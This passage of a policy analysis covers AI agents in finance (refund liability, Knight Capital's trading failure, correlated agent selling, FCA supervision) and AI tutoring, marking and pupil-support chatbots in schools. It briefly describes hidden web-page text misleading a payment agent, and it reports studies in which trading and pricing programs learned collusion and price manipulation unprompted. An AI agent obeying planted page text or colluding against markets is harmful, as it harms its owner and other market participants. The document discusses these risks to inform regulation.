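| A fraudster tricks the agent into making a bank transfer | Uncertain: the refund scheme assumes that the fraudster deceived a person |

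The refund scheme in the last row requires banks to reimburse victims of many transfer scams, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost. Its rules describe a fraudster who deceives a consumer. If hidden text on a web page misled an agent while its owner was asleep, the bank could argue that nobody deceived her. It would be odd for her to lose protection because she used software instead of reading the page herself, so regulators should decide whether the scheme covers such cases before these payments become common.

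Credit cards offer more protection. For most purchases costing between £100 and £30,000, the card company shares the seller's liability if the seller breaks the contract or misdescribes the product. But this protection usually depends on a direct chain between customer, card company and seller. An agent's provider could break that chain if it takes the customer's money and then pays the seller itself.

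American rules on electronic transfers don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave someone the means to make it and hadn't yet told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to use it. This makes sense when a customer lends her card to a relative. But if the rule also applies to software, a customer whose agent overspends might have no right to a refund from her bank.

According to Legal 500's summary, UK regulators said in a joint statement that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the legal duties of the organisation that deploys it. This helps settle who is responsible when a bank supplies the agent, but it helps less when the customer's agent comes from a technology company, because the bank may only have followed what looked like a valid instruction.

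### Knight Capital and the controls on one firm

Automated trading could go wrong within minutes long before language models. Knight Capital, an American broker, installed new software for the start of trading on 1 August 2012. A technician failed to install it on one of eight servers, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A signal used by the new software activated the old code. According to a later US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

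Knight had several chances to prevent this. Its system sent 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that filled with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. While trying to repair the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which spread the problem to them.

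Pre-trade limits are meant to stop such orders before they reach an exchange. The firm's system checks each order's size, its price against the market, the number of orders in the last few seconds, and the firm's total exposure. It rejects any order that exceeds a limit. The SEC had required such controls since 2010 and fined Knight $12 million for inadequate ones.

A shutdown control blocks new orders and cancels those still waiting. If Knight had stopped trading after one minute, it would have lost about $10 million at its average rate of loss, instead of $460 million. It would still have owned the shares it had bought by then, so somebody has to know how to sell them without pushing prices down further. The control also has to act automatically when losses pass a threshold, because 45 minutes is not long for people to find the cause of an unfamiliar fault.

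These controls suit AI trading agents well, but they protect only the firm that uses them, and each firm sees only its own trades.

### When many agents react alike

Suppose 50 firms each have an agent that is allowed to sell up to $20 million of a company's shares at once. When bad news arrives, each agent has a 10% chance of selling the full amount. If the agents decide independently, about five will sell, and the chance that at least 15 sell is less than 1 in 10,000. If all 50 run on the same model and react identically, there is a 10% chance that they all sell together, putting $1 billion of shares on the market. In both cases, the average amount sold is $100 million and every firm stays within its limit.

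Using different models would reduce this danger but might not remove it. Members of a public-private forum on AI warned that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can cause correlated failures even when firms' models differ, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). For example, two unrelated models may both rely on the same faulty news feed. The minutes record only members' opinions, but the survey shows that firms share suppliers, with the three largest providers of access to AI models accounting for 54% of the relationships firms reported.

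Agents may also learn to cooperate without anyone telling them to. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School study in which simulated trading programs that didn't communicate could still end up manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to one another's trades. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) earlier measured a similar effect in a simulated market for goods. Each program repeatedly set its own price, could see earlier prices and tried only to increase its own profit.

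With two sellers, the programs' profits rose on average 85% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopoly would earn. The average was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The programs had in effect learned to punish a rival for price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to lower its price, the other lowered its own in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

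This is strong evidence that such behaviour can arise without an agreement, but weaker evidence that it will arise in share trading. The programs were much simpler than language models and needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. The market was also stable, whereas in real markets traders come and go and news changes what a share is worth.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a classic herding test, in which a trader can follow either a private clue or the crowd. The models relied on their private clue more than human traders did, although instructions to maximise profit could make them follow the crowd when that was the profitable choice. This result is reassuring about the risk of models copying other traders, but less so about the risk of many traders using the same model, because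 50 copies of the same model can make the same trade without observing each other.

Only someone who can see the whole market can deal with the risk that faulty AI models cause a crash. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, suggested in June that regulators consider "circuit breakers or kill switches" to stop trading market-wide if that happens. *Agents of Change, Indeed*, a critical blog post, quotes her and objects that finance still fails at more basic security. Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers that pause trading after a large fall. These give people time to think, but they also stop anyone who wants to buy, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it. Supervisors could reduce the need for halts by giving widely used models the same invented bad news and testing how they respond.

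### What the supervisors want

Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led the UK's main inquiry into these questions. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) uses a scale much like the five levels of Feng and colleagues. Mills expects few parts of finance to become fully autonomous. His most distinctive argument is that, as autonomy grows, the danger moves from harm within one firm to harm across the system. He therefore wants the FCA itself to use AI to look for patterns that no single firm can see. He also recommends monitoring the move to autonomous models and building the foundations for customers' agents.

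The FCA has begun to act on six of his seven recommendations, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The exception is a new public service to help people with financial decisions. The FCA also says that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near misses.

The FCA gets some of its evidence by working with firms before they launch a product. Firms try out early ideas in its Supercharged Sandbox, and its AI Live Testing programme supports those ready to use AI with real customers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), both contributed to the examples of good and poor practice that the FCA published in October. One firm kept a live list of signs that a customer might be vulnerable, which its chatbot used to decide when to pass people to human advisers. Another tested AI-written replies to complaints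 on a sample of consumers, who found them clearer.

Other firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. Staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge a decision, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The examples can help a bank write its own rules, but they are observations rather than trials, so they don't show how much harm each practice prevents.

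The FCA also warns firms not to rely too heavily on a "human in the loop". According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), if a person repeatedly has to step in to prevent bad outcomes, the firm should consider changing the model or how it is used. Green makes a similar argument about government algorithms. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants wanted risk managers to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits, because checking how a complex model works inside was no longer practical.

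The FCA plans to develop a "trusted framework" for customers' agents with industry, other regulators and AI developers. It will cover identity, delegated authority, execution and accountability, which are most of the steps in the insurance example. The plan has little detail yet. It needs to specify who refunds a customer whose genuine agent made a bad payment, since better proof of identity won't settle that.

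The Financial Stability Board's final practices, published in October 2026, attach risk-based conditions to human approval, which suits the differences between advising, paying and trading. They also drop the comparison of an agent to a "synthetic employee", because that comparison could have led banks to overlook errors shared by many copies of the same agent.

US regulators have asked banks about AI, and specific answers will be the most useful. A supervisor needs to know how many of a bank's agents can move money without approval, how much each could lose before anyone noticed, and how long it would take to shut them down. A bank that can't provide these details isn't ready to give its agents more authority.

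### Senior managers and new powers

No firm that contributed to Mills's review argued for changing the Senior Managers Regime, the UK rules that hold named executives accountable for their areas. According to Mondaq, the FCA doesn't expect these managers to be experts in a model's technical details, but they must understand enough to challenge its use.

Senior managers can control an agent by refusing to buy it, hiring more reviewers or shutting it down. They have less control when the agent comes from an outside supplier. Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts for the most important third-party systems. The FCA suggests negotiating advance notice of model changes. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get this notice, in which case its managers should allow the agent to do less.

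Officials disagree about whether regulators need more power. Mills told the Financial Times that the FCA would need greater authority to keep up, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October that his priority was to use existing powers fully, though the boundary between regulated advice and general information may eventually have to move.

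The same committee had earlier criticised regulators for a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026) rejected that description in April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. In June, however, she said that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". The two statements are compatible, since a regulator can be working hard on a problem that its rules don't yet cover, but they suggest that the committee had a point about the rules.

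### The cost of keeping agents out

Delaying the use of agents has a cost in finance too. Mills reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, about 900,000 people have no bank account and £300 billion is in low-interest accounts. If agents moved all of it to accounts paying one percentage point more, savers would gain £3 billion a year. The true gain would be smaller, because some people want instant access and banks might cut their best rates if everyone switched to them.

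Banks could also use AI against crime. The FCA's Jessica Rusu told the Treasury Committee that financial crime costs the UK about £15 billion a year, according to Legal 500. AI helps criminals too, so a bank that waits may fall behind them. For borrowers, the main benefit may be speed, though a fast refusal helps only if it is correct. The head of Taktile, who has an interest in the estimate because his company sells AI systems to banks, told PYMNTS that a small business could get an answer on a loan in five minutes instead of 14 days.

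The strongest reason to allow regulated agents is that people already use unregulated ones. Mills found that around 26% of people trust general tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. But only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse if they act on that advice and it is wrong, according to The Paypers. If banks don't offer a regulated alternative, many of these people will keep asking chatbots rather than turn to a human adviser, who may be too expensive for them.

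Transfers between a customer's own instant-access accounts are a sensible place to start, but even these could become dangerous at scale. Suppose a million customers use the same agent and each keeps £5,000 at the same bank. If a rival raises its rate, or a false rumour spreads about the bank, £5 billion could leave in an afternoon. Every transfer would be within the agent's mandate and might be right for the customer. Mills raises the possibility of money moving continuously between accounts, though mainly because this could change prices and products. An agent's provider could spread ordinary switches over several days at little cost to savers, but in a real panic each customer would want her own agent to move her money first.

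## Education: tutoring, marking and pupil support

A school may not find out for a year that an AI tutor has taught its pupils badly. Early signs can be misleading, because pupils who get a lot of help finish more exercises and often enjoy the lesson more, whether or not they could do the same work alone.

The users are often children, who may not notice a bad explanation, and a wrong final mark can keep them from getting a place on a course.

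### When practice scores mislead

The best-known warning comes from a trial at a large high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups among nearly a thousand pupils practising maths. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. The third had no AI. According to PsyPost, the trial ran in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute sessions in about 50 classrooms.

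GPT Base raised practice grades by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. When the pupils later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, but Bastani and colleagues don't claim that its practice gain led to extra learning.

A school that looked only at practice grades would have judged both tutors a success. Asking the pupils would not have helped much, because those who used AI overestimated how well they were learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

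An experiment with American undergraduates had a more positive result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the sessions allowed AI. In a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays without AI.

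The two results are compatible. The undergraduates were older, their pay depended on their performance, and most of those who used AI worked with it, while about 9% mainly had it write for them. The first essays from this 9% got higher ratings than those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later. Students chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated may have differed in other ways. Still, both studies suggest that a tutor should make pupils do some of the thinking.

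### Tutors who approve each message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of AI tutoring with prior human approval, run by Google and the maths platform Eedi with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered a prewritten hint or a text chat, depending on the pupil's group. It randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor working alone or to Google's LearnLM model. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it.

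| Share of pupils who... | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake at the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning because pupils answered that question before getting any help with it. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so the lead may be due to chance. Pupils also reached the next topic too soon for this result to show what they would remember a month later.

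Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. They later reviewed the 926 drafts they had changed and found no harmful content and five factual errors. This count would leave out any error in the drafts they had sent unchanged.

In 44.3% of the edits, tutors adjusted the pace rather than correcting facts, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. These edits affected about 11% of all drafts, which an unsupervised LearnLM would have sent unchanged. The trial is therefore good evidence for a model working with a skilled tutor, but much weaker evidence for the model alone.

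An earlier system left even more to the tutor. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that suggests replies when a tutor clicks a button. Pupils never interact with the AI. The trial covered 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils aged roughly 8 to 12, in a US school district where many families have low incomes. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass a short test at the end of a session, and the gain was up to 9 points among pupils of lower-rated tutors. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

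Wang and colleagues had planned to measure year-end maths scores, but pupils often moved between tutors with and without the tool, so the trial could not isolate its effect. A rough calculation put the likely gain from a full year at 0.024 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 51st percentile. The tool looks most useful where tutors are inexperienced, though nobody has shown a lasting gain even there.

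### Tutors that reply directly

In several newer trials, the AI messaged pupils directly. *One Click Away*, by Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, followed pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Some were randomly assigned to practise on Khan Academy's maths website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches pupils without giving answers. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than those of the other pupils over a school year.

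Practice on Khan Academy without AI produces similar gains, so Khanmigo itself may have added little. One reason is that pupils rarely used it. They consulted it on a third of the days they practised and after only 17% of their mistakes, according to LA School Report. Khan Academy points out that the comparison group also used other educational software, so the benefit over lessons with no software could be larger. Oreopoulos and colleagues have since tested a chatbot that appears without being asked. Chalkbeat reports that its users worked more slowly but answered more accurately.

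A trial in Sierra Leone, reported in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) by Google and Fab AI, found a larger gain. It covered 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. In half the classrooms, teachers built about two maths lessons a week around Gemini's Guided Learning feature for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the lesson, pupils chatted with Gemini in pairs, and the teacher then led a discussion. On tests set by an outside organisation, these classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile.

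The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be very small. The AEA RCT Registry lists 1,423 pupils in the balanced panel, about 81% of those who enrolled. The trial cannot separate Gemini's effect from that of tablets, pair work and newly planned lessons. Stronger pupils benefited more. The researchers estimate that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, so an average gain can overstate the benefit to the pupils who most need a tutor.

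Google equates the overall gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, which is hard to believe after eight weeks. A trial of an AI tutor for Python programming similarly reported a gain of six to nine months. The tutor's inventor, Angel Chung, told The Hechinger Report that the conversion to months was "not a perfect estimate". Schools should ask for the test scores instead.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested Medly, an AI tutor for science GCSEs, which pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils assigned to Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than a comparison group that revised as usual. But 31% of the 929 pupils who took the first test missed the final one (33.2% of the comparison group and 27.7% of the Medly group). If the comparison group lost more of its strongest pupils, the result overstates Medly's benefit.

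*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. "Equivalent" here means that the difference between them was within 0.25 standard deviations of the learning gains. That margin is wide enough to include differences a school would care about, and GRE candidates, unlike school pupils, are adults who have chosen to study.

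The largest recent trial supports giving teachers control over the design of AI tools. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Their instructors designed the AI tools, and students did better in supervised, in-person exams. Because the tools differed, the result is evidence for having instructors design them, not for any particular product.

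The trials vary in how well they tested what people could do without the AI:

| Trial | Who checked the AI's messages first? | Test of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nobody | Maths test after AI access ended |
| Contractor and Reyes | Nobody | Tests without AI, at once and a week later |
| LearnLM and Eedi | A tutor, every time | First question on the next topic, before any help |
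| Tutor CoPilot | The tutor, who chose whether to use a suggestion | Short test at the end of a session |
| Khanmigo | Nobody | Maths achievement each term |
| Gemini in Sierra Leone | Nobody, but a teacher led the lesson | Outside test at the end of the trial |
| Instructor-designed AI | It depended on the tool | Supervised, in-person exams |

Contractor and Reyes provide the clearest evidence of what students remember after a delay, and even they waited only a week.

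### Marking

Studies of automated marking usually measure how closely the software agrees with human examiners. *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* tested this on short answers in macroeconomics. Ranking answers correctly is useful, but it doesn't guarantee correct marks. An AI could put every essay in the right order and still give each one three marks too few. Every pupil less than three marks above a grade boundary would then get the wrong grade.

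Good average agreement can also hide unfairness to one group. Suppose an AI marks 1,000 essays and is four marks too harsh on the 100 by pupils still learning the language. If it marks the rest correctly, its average error is only 0.4 marks. A school can check for this by having teachers mark some essays from each group without seeing the AI's marks. If the gap between the AI's mark and the teacher's typically varies by about five marks, roughly 50 essays from a group give an 80% chance of detecting a two-mark bias. The teachers may share the bias, so they should mark without seeing pupils' names where possible.

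In 2025, Massachusetts corrected about 1,400 essay scores from its state tests after a fault in the AI scoring. A teacher reading her own pupils' essays had noticed that the scores looked wrong. She could tell because she had the essays and knew the pupils, but a pupil who sees only a score has little reason to suspect a fault.

When the pandemic cancelled exams in England in 2020, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed, and it lowered almost 40% of A-level grades. The model relied more on teachers' grades in small classes, which tended to favour private schools. The government abandoned the adjusted grades within days, but some universities had already filled their courses. The case shows that a correction can come too late to give a pupil back a lost place. It is not evidence about how well AI marks essays, because the model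 did not assess any pupil's work.

Appeals should be free and go to a teacher who re-marks the work without seeing the first mark, and who finishes before any college or university relies on the grade. Even a good appeals system is a poor measure of accuracy, because pupils rarely appeal against marks that are too high, and confident families are more likely to appeal than others. To measure accuracy, the school still needs to re-mark a random sample.

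Comments on a draft need much less protection than final grades. A pupil can ignore a bad comment, ask the teacher about it or correct any resulting mistake in the next draft, so an agent could send comments directly while the teacher reads a sample. For a final grade, the agent should at most propose a mark, and even proposing one puts the agent in the EU's high-risk class.

Teachers may defer to a mark they have already seen, so using the agent as a second marker would be safer. For example, a teacher marks 200 essays, the agent marks them separately, and another teacher re-marks those on which the two differ by more than an agreed amount. If they differ on 15%, that teacher has 30 essays to read, plus a random sample of the rest. This saves time only in schools that already mark everything twice, while in other schools it adds a check that takes some time.

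### Pupils in distress

Some schools also want chatbots to support pupils' mental health. On 2 December 2024, Utah signed its first regulatory agreement of this kind with ElizaChat, which makes an app that schools can offer to teenagers. According to TechBuzz News (2024), the app helps them talk about relationships, emotions and personal goals.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* page says that participating school districts introduce the app in phases, with parental consent, and that the app does not provide therapy. It must assess risk, tell users that it is an AI and immediately refer high-risk cases to a trusted adult. The company reports regularly to the state on performance, safety and outcomes, but the page gives no results.

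If the app accidentally has a conversation that only a licensed therapist may have, the company gets 30 days to fix the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. Thirty days is reasonable for a software fix, but the school should stop such conversations in the meantime.

Before the agreement, ElizaChat's founder argued in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Young Utahns struggle with their mental health* (2024) that it was "unsafe to not bring solutions to the market". He has a product to sell, but many teenagers wait a long time for help or never ask for it, and some may find it easier to tell a chatbot first. His argument is strongest if the app leads more pupils to talk to a person, so the pilot should count how many pupils reach a counsellor and how quickly. Hours of use are a less useful measure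 because they could mean that pupils are talking to the app instead.

Some disclosures must go to a person at once, whatever the chatbot's own judgement:

- Suicidal thoughts, self-harm or a recent attempt
- Abuse, neglect or sexual exploitation
- A threat to hurt somebody else
- Signs of psychosis, an overdose or another medical emergency

Alerts should normally go to the school's safeguarding lead or an emergency service. An automatic message to a parent could endanger a pupil who has just disclosed abuse at home. If a pupil can use the app at 2 a.m. and nobody reads alerts until 8 a.m., the school should either arrange night cover or close the app at night and show pupils a crisis line.

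Detection will produce many false alarms. Suppose ten of a school's 1,000 pupils are in serious danger during a term, and the app detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. The safeguarding lead will receive about 59 alerts, of which nine are real, and no alert about the tenth pupil. Finding nine pupils in danger is well worth the needless conversations. But the school needs enough staff to follow up all 59 alerts, and it can't treat the absence of an alert as proof that a pupil is safe.

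### Rules in England and New York

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for England, addresses many of these problems. Under the January 2026 version, an AI tutor should start with hints, ask the pupil for a first step, and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. Products should report how often pupils try to make the AI do their thinking. They should also have time limits, avoid flattery, and never imply that the software has feelings.

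The Department for Education lists warning signs about pupils' welfare, including mentions of suicide, night-time use and phrases such as "no one will help". Products should alert the school's safeguarding lead, whose contact details the school must enter before it can activate the product. Suppliers should test each new version before release.

The rule on full solutions fits the evidence from Turkey. It may be too strict for older students, since the undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's experiment learned more with an ordinary chatbot. The edits in the LearnLM trial also show that a tutor can irritate pupils by withholding help for too long. A tutor could comply with every part of the rule and still teach nothing, and pupils mostly ignored Khanmigo, which follows much the same principle. Schools therefore need test results as well.

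New York City Public Schools, the largest school system in the US, has banned software with generative AI for pupils up to grade 8 (about age 13) in the 2026–27 school year, with exceptions for assistive technology. High schools can apply to join one of five pilots, most of which involve less than an hour a week. Staff may use AI to plan lessons but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide whether a pupil moves up a year. Only qualified staff may provide counselling.

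The ban protects young children from tools that nobody has tested properly on them, but it also means the city won't learn whether a supervised tutor could help a 12-year-old who is behind in maths. The city may not learn much from the pilots either, because schools that apply are likely to be keener on AI than those that don't. If more schools apply than the city can support, it could choose among them at random and use the rest as a comparison group. The city's existing approval process covers privacy and security, and officials say they want to add checks on bias and effectiveness.

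Schools can also set rules by contract. In September, Microsoft and two teachers' unions announced a privacy and safety standard that becomes legally enforceable once a district writes it into its Microsoft agreement, according to Fortune (2026). It gives districts control over how AI products handle pupils' data. A district could require notice of model updates in the same way. Advertising needs a rule too. The Utah Legislature (2025) lets mental health chatbots advertise a product if they clearly label the advertisement, whereas under England's standards suppliers should not mix teaching with advertising. England's approach is better for children, who may not recognise a labelled advertisement as a sales pitch.

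### A staged plan for one tutor

Suppose a group of schools wants an AI maths tutor for 13-year-olds. The tutor can see the current exercise and the pupil's answers to it, but not other records, and it cannot change a mark. It could go through the usual stages like this:

| Stage | Who checks the tutor's messages? | What it must achieve to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Teachers compare its drafts with human tutors' replies in real chats, and pupils never see the drafts | No harmful drafts, and an alert for every invented sign of distress that testers insert |
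| Prior approval, for one term | A tutor approves or edits each message | Tutors change the content or pace of fewer than 5% of drafts, and other teachers find almost no errors in a sample of approved ones |
| Retrospective review, for one term | A teacher reads every conversation the same day | Better results than the comparison group in a delayed test without AI |
| Sampled review | A teacher reads a tenth of conversations, and every one that raises an alert | The schools repeat the delayed test each year |

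LearnLM would have failed the second stage, because tutors changed the pace of about 11% of its drafts. The schools should agree on the exact limits in advance.

The schools randomly assign half of the classes to use the tutor. The other half, the comparison group, spend the same time on the same exercises without AI. If the comparison classes had ordinary lessons instead, a gain might come entirely from the extra practice, as may have happened with Khanmigo. If the tutor works, the comparison classes get it next, which limits how long they lose out.

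Four weeks after the last session, every pupil takes a delayed test, supervised and without AI. Somebody independent of the supplier writes it, includes some unfamiliar problems, and marks it without knowing which pupils had the AI tutor. The Medly trial lost nearly a third of its pupils, so schools hold the test in lesson time and follow up anyone absent. The test belongs in the retrospective stage, because good results under prior approval would partly reflect the human tutors' work.

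The schools also record how often pupils use the tutor after a mistake, how often they ask it for the answer, and how results differ between weaker and stronger pupils. Practice scores and satisfaction can help explain a result but don't count towards moving to the next stage.

The trial needs about 54 classes of 25 pupils to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations. This assumes that an earlier test explains half the variation in scores and that pupils in the same class have moderately similar results (a correlation of 0.1). Detecting a gain as small as Khanmigo's would take about eight times as many classes.

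The schools stop using the tutor if its classes score at least 0.1 standard deviations below the other classes in the delayed test. In a trial of this size, this rule has about an 8% chance of stopping a tutor that makes no difference and a 92% chance of stopping one that lowers scores by 0.2 standard deviations. The schools also stop if weaker pupils clearly fall behind, even if the average rises. They pause the tutor at once if it sends harmful content, fails to pass on a sign of danger, or changes version without notice. Gemini changed version during the Sierra Leone trial, which is realistic but makes it harder to say which version produced the gain.

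The plan takes about a school year, which may be too slow for pupils who need help now. Schools can shorten the wait by offering the tutor first to pupils who are behind and have no other tutoring, as long as they choose among them at random if places are limited. A good result would justify using the tutor in class with a teacher present. Using it at home would need a separate trial, because no teacher would be there to notice that a pupil was confused, copying answers or upset.
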